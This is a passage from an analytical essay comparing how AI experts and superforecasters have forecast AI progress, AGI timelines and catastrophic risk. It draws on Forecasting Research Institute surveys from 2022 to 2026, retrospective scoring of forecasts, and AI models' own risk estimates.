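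That calculation assumes that the 1% would stay the same, and there is a decent argument that it shouldn't. If AI improves quickly, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare. Someone who was wrong about the speed might also want to reconsider their other assumptions about AI. But a high exam score doesn't show whether a system has goals of its own, whether people will give it power, or whether it could reach the last survivors.

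The lack of a catastrophe so far is also little help in judging which group was right. Even the AI experts thought one very unlikely by 2030, so if that year passes without one, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.003.

### How the same people have changed since 2025

In June 2025 FRI started a new panel, which it surveys regularly over three years. Panelists answer separately instead of debating each other as the tournament's participants did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

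The panel's superforecasters come from the same pool as the tournament's, but its experts are quite different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The tournament's 32 AI experts had volunteered for months of argument about human extinction. If the panel's experts give different forecasts, the reason may simply be that they are different people.

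Following individuals avoids this problem. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows several well-known forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. During 2025 both pushed back their dates for general AI, and in 2026 both moved them earlier again, so people who are very worried about AI can also change their minds in both directions.

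The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) makes a larger comparison of this kind, using 264 experts and superforecasters from the panel. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 twice, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026, on a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

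| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Both groups raised their ratings, but the superforecasters raised theirs twice as much, which closed more than half the gap. In the tournament, the superforecasters' extinction estimate had moved away from the experts'. Nine months of AI news seem to have done more to bring the groups together on this question than the debate did on extinction.

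Events may not be the only reason the superforecasters raised their ratings. FRI published early results in November 2025, so the superforecasters could have seen the experts' higher ratings and moved towards them. Most individual changes were small. 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The scale measures how much AI will matter, for good or ill, so a superforecaster could move from the credit card level to the electricity level without becoming more afraid of extinction. 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

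The two groups now also give similar dates for artificial general intelligence. In both groups, the median forecast is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the tournament, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did.

The old and new dates aren't directly comparable, because FRI changed the definition. In 2022, the system had to pass a Turing test and a few other trials. In 2026, it had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The new definition looks much harder to meet, so the superforecasters' move to an earlier date probably reflects a real change of view. The experts' date moved from 2046 to 2050,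 and either the harder definition or the new sample alone could explain that delay.

The new dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century. An expert with the median answers, who sees a 20% chance that it won't, would put the chance of AGI by about 2057 at 50%.

Another complication is that respondents had to predict other people's opinions, namely when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on an earlier question with a similar design after presenting such predictions as ordinary probabilities.

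### How forecasts made since 2025 have done

The superforecasters may have been catching up because they had more to correct. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

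Todd, a writer on FRI's panel, included his own mistakes. He had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. The top score had reached 94% by September. Specialists may also have been wrong by decades. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

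An interim count like this is somewhat biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. A forecast that was too slow is proved wrong as soon as AI reaches the milestone early, but one that was too fast can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Still, FrontierMath scores exceeded the forecasts by so much that neither problem could explain much of the gap.

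Other forecasters did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on five tests related to AI research. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the median was 88%, and the best system reached 80.9%. The medians were too low on the tests of cybersecurity and computer use. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though these forecasters weren't in the tournament and were predicting only a year ahead.

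By 2026 the superforecasters no longer clearly expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In the spring survey, their median date for AI completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Superforecasters were also the most bullish about AI's ability to forecast. According to FRI's summary of another survey, their median date for AI beating them on FRI's forecasting benchmark was 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report differs greatly from that account. An AI model matched the superforecasters on that benchmark in July 2026.

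The sceptics have had one success, on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Many superforecasters accepted in 2022 that AI might become very capable but doubted that it would transform the economy quickly, and the record so far is compatible with that doubt.

### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

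In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel a version of the tournament's catastrophe question, with the same threshold for deaths. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (FRI, 2026) gives the experts' overall medians, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) gives their answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

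| Experts' median, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave, and almost exactly halfway, in log-odds, between their forecast and the superforecasters'. This more likely reflects the change of sample than the compromise that the tournament failed to produce, since economists and think-tank researchers had no particular reason to start out as worried as the tournament's volunteers.

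The panel's 2030 figure also implies about 50% more risk per year than the tournament experts' 0.35%. The two figures are close, but the panel's covers about four and a half years and the experts' covers just over eight.

The median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if AI progress to 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. A superforecaster who accepts that link, and who now thinks rapid progress is more likely after having underestimated AI, should raise their estimate of the risk as well as expect AGI sooner. FRI's summary gives median catastrophe estimates only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters have done this.

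The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. A superforecaster can expect such an event and still think extinction very unlikely without contradiction, because even the threshold for a catastrophe is about 16 million times as many deaths.

Estimates from other surveys can look far more alarming because they include smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of catastrophic outcomes included a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

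FRI has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, nearly the same as the tournament's AI experts and almost six times the superforecasters' figure. The best models now forecast short-run questions about as well as superforecasters do, so two groups with similar short-run accuracy have again given very different long-run forecasts. The models' forecasts aren't independent evidence, though, because the models were probably trained on the tournament's results and much of the argument about them. Their estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.
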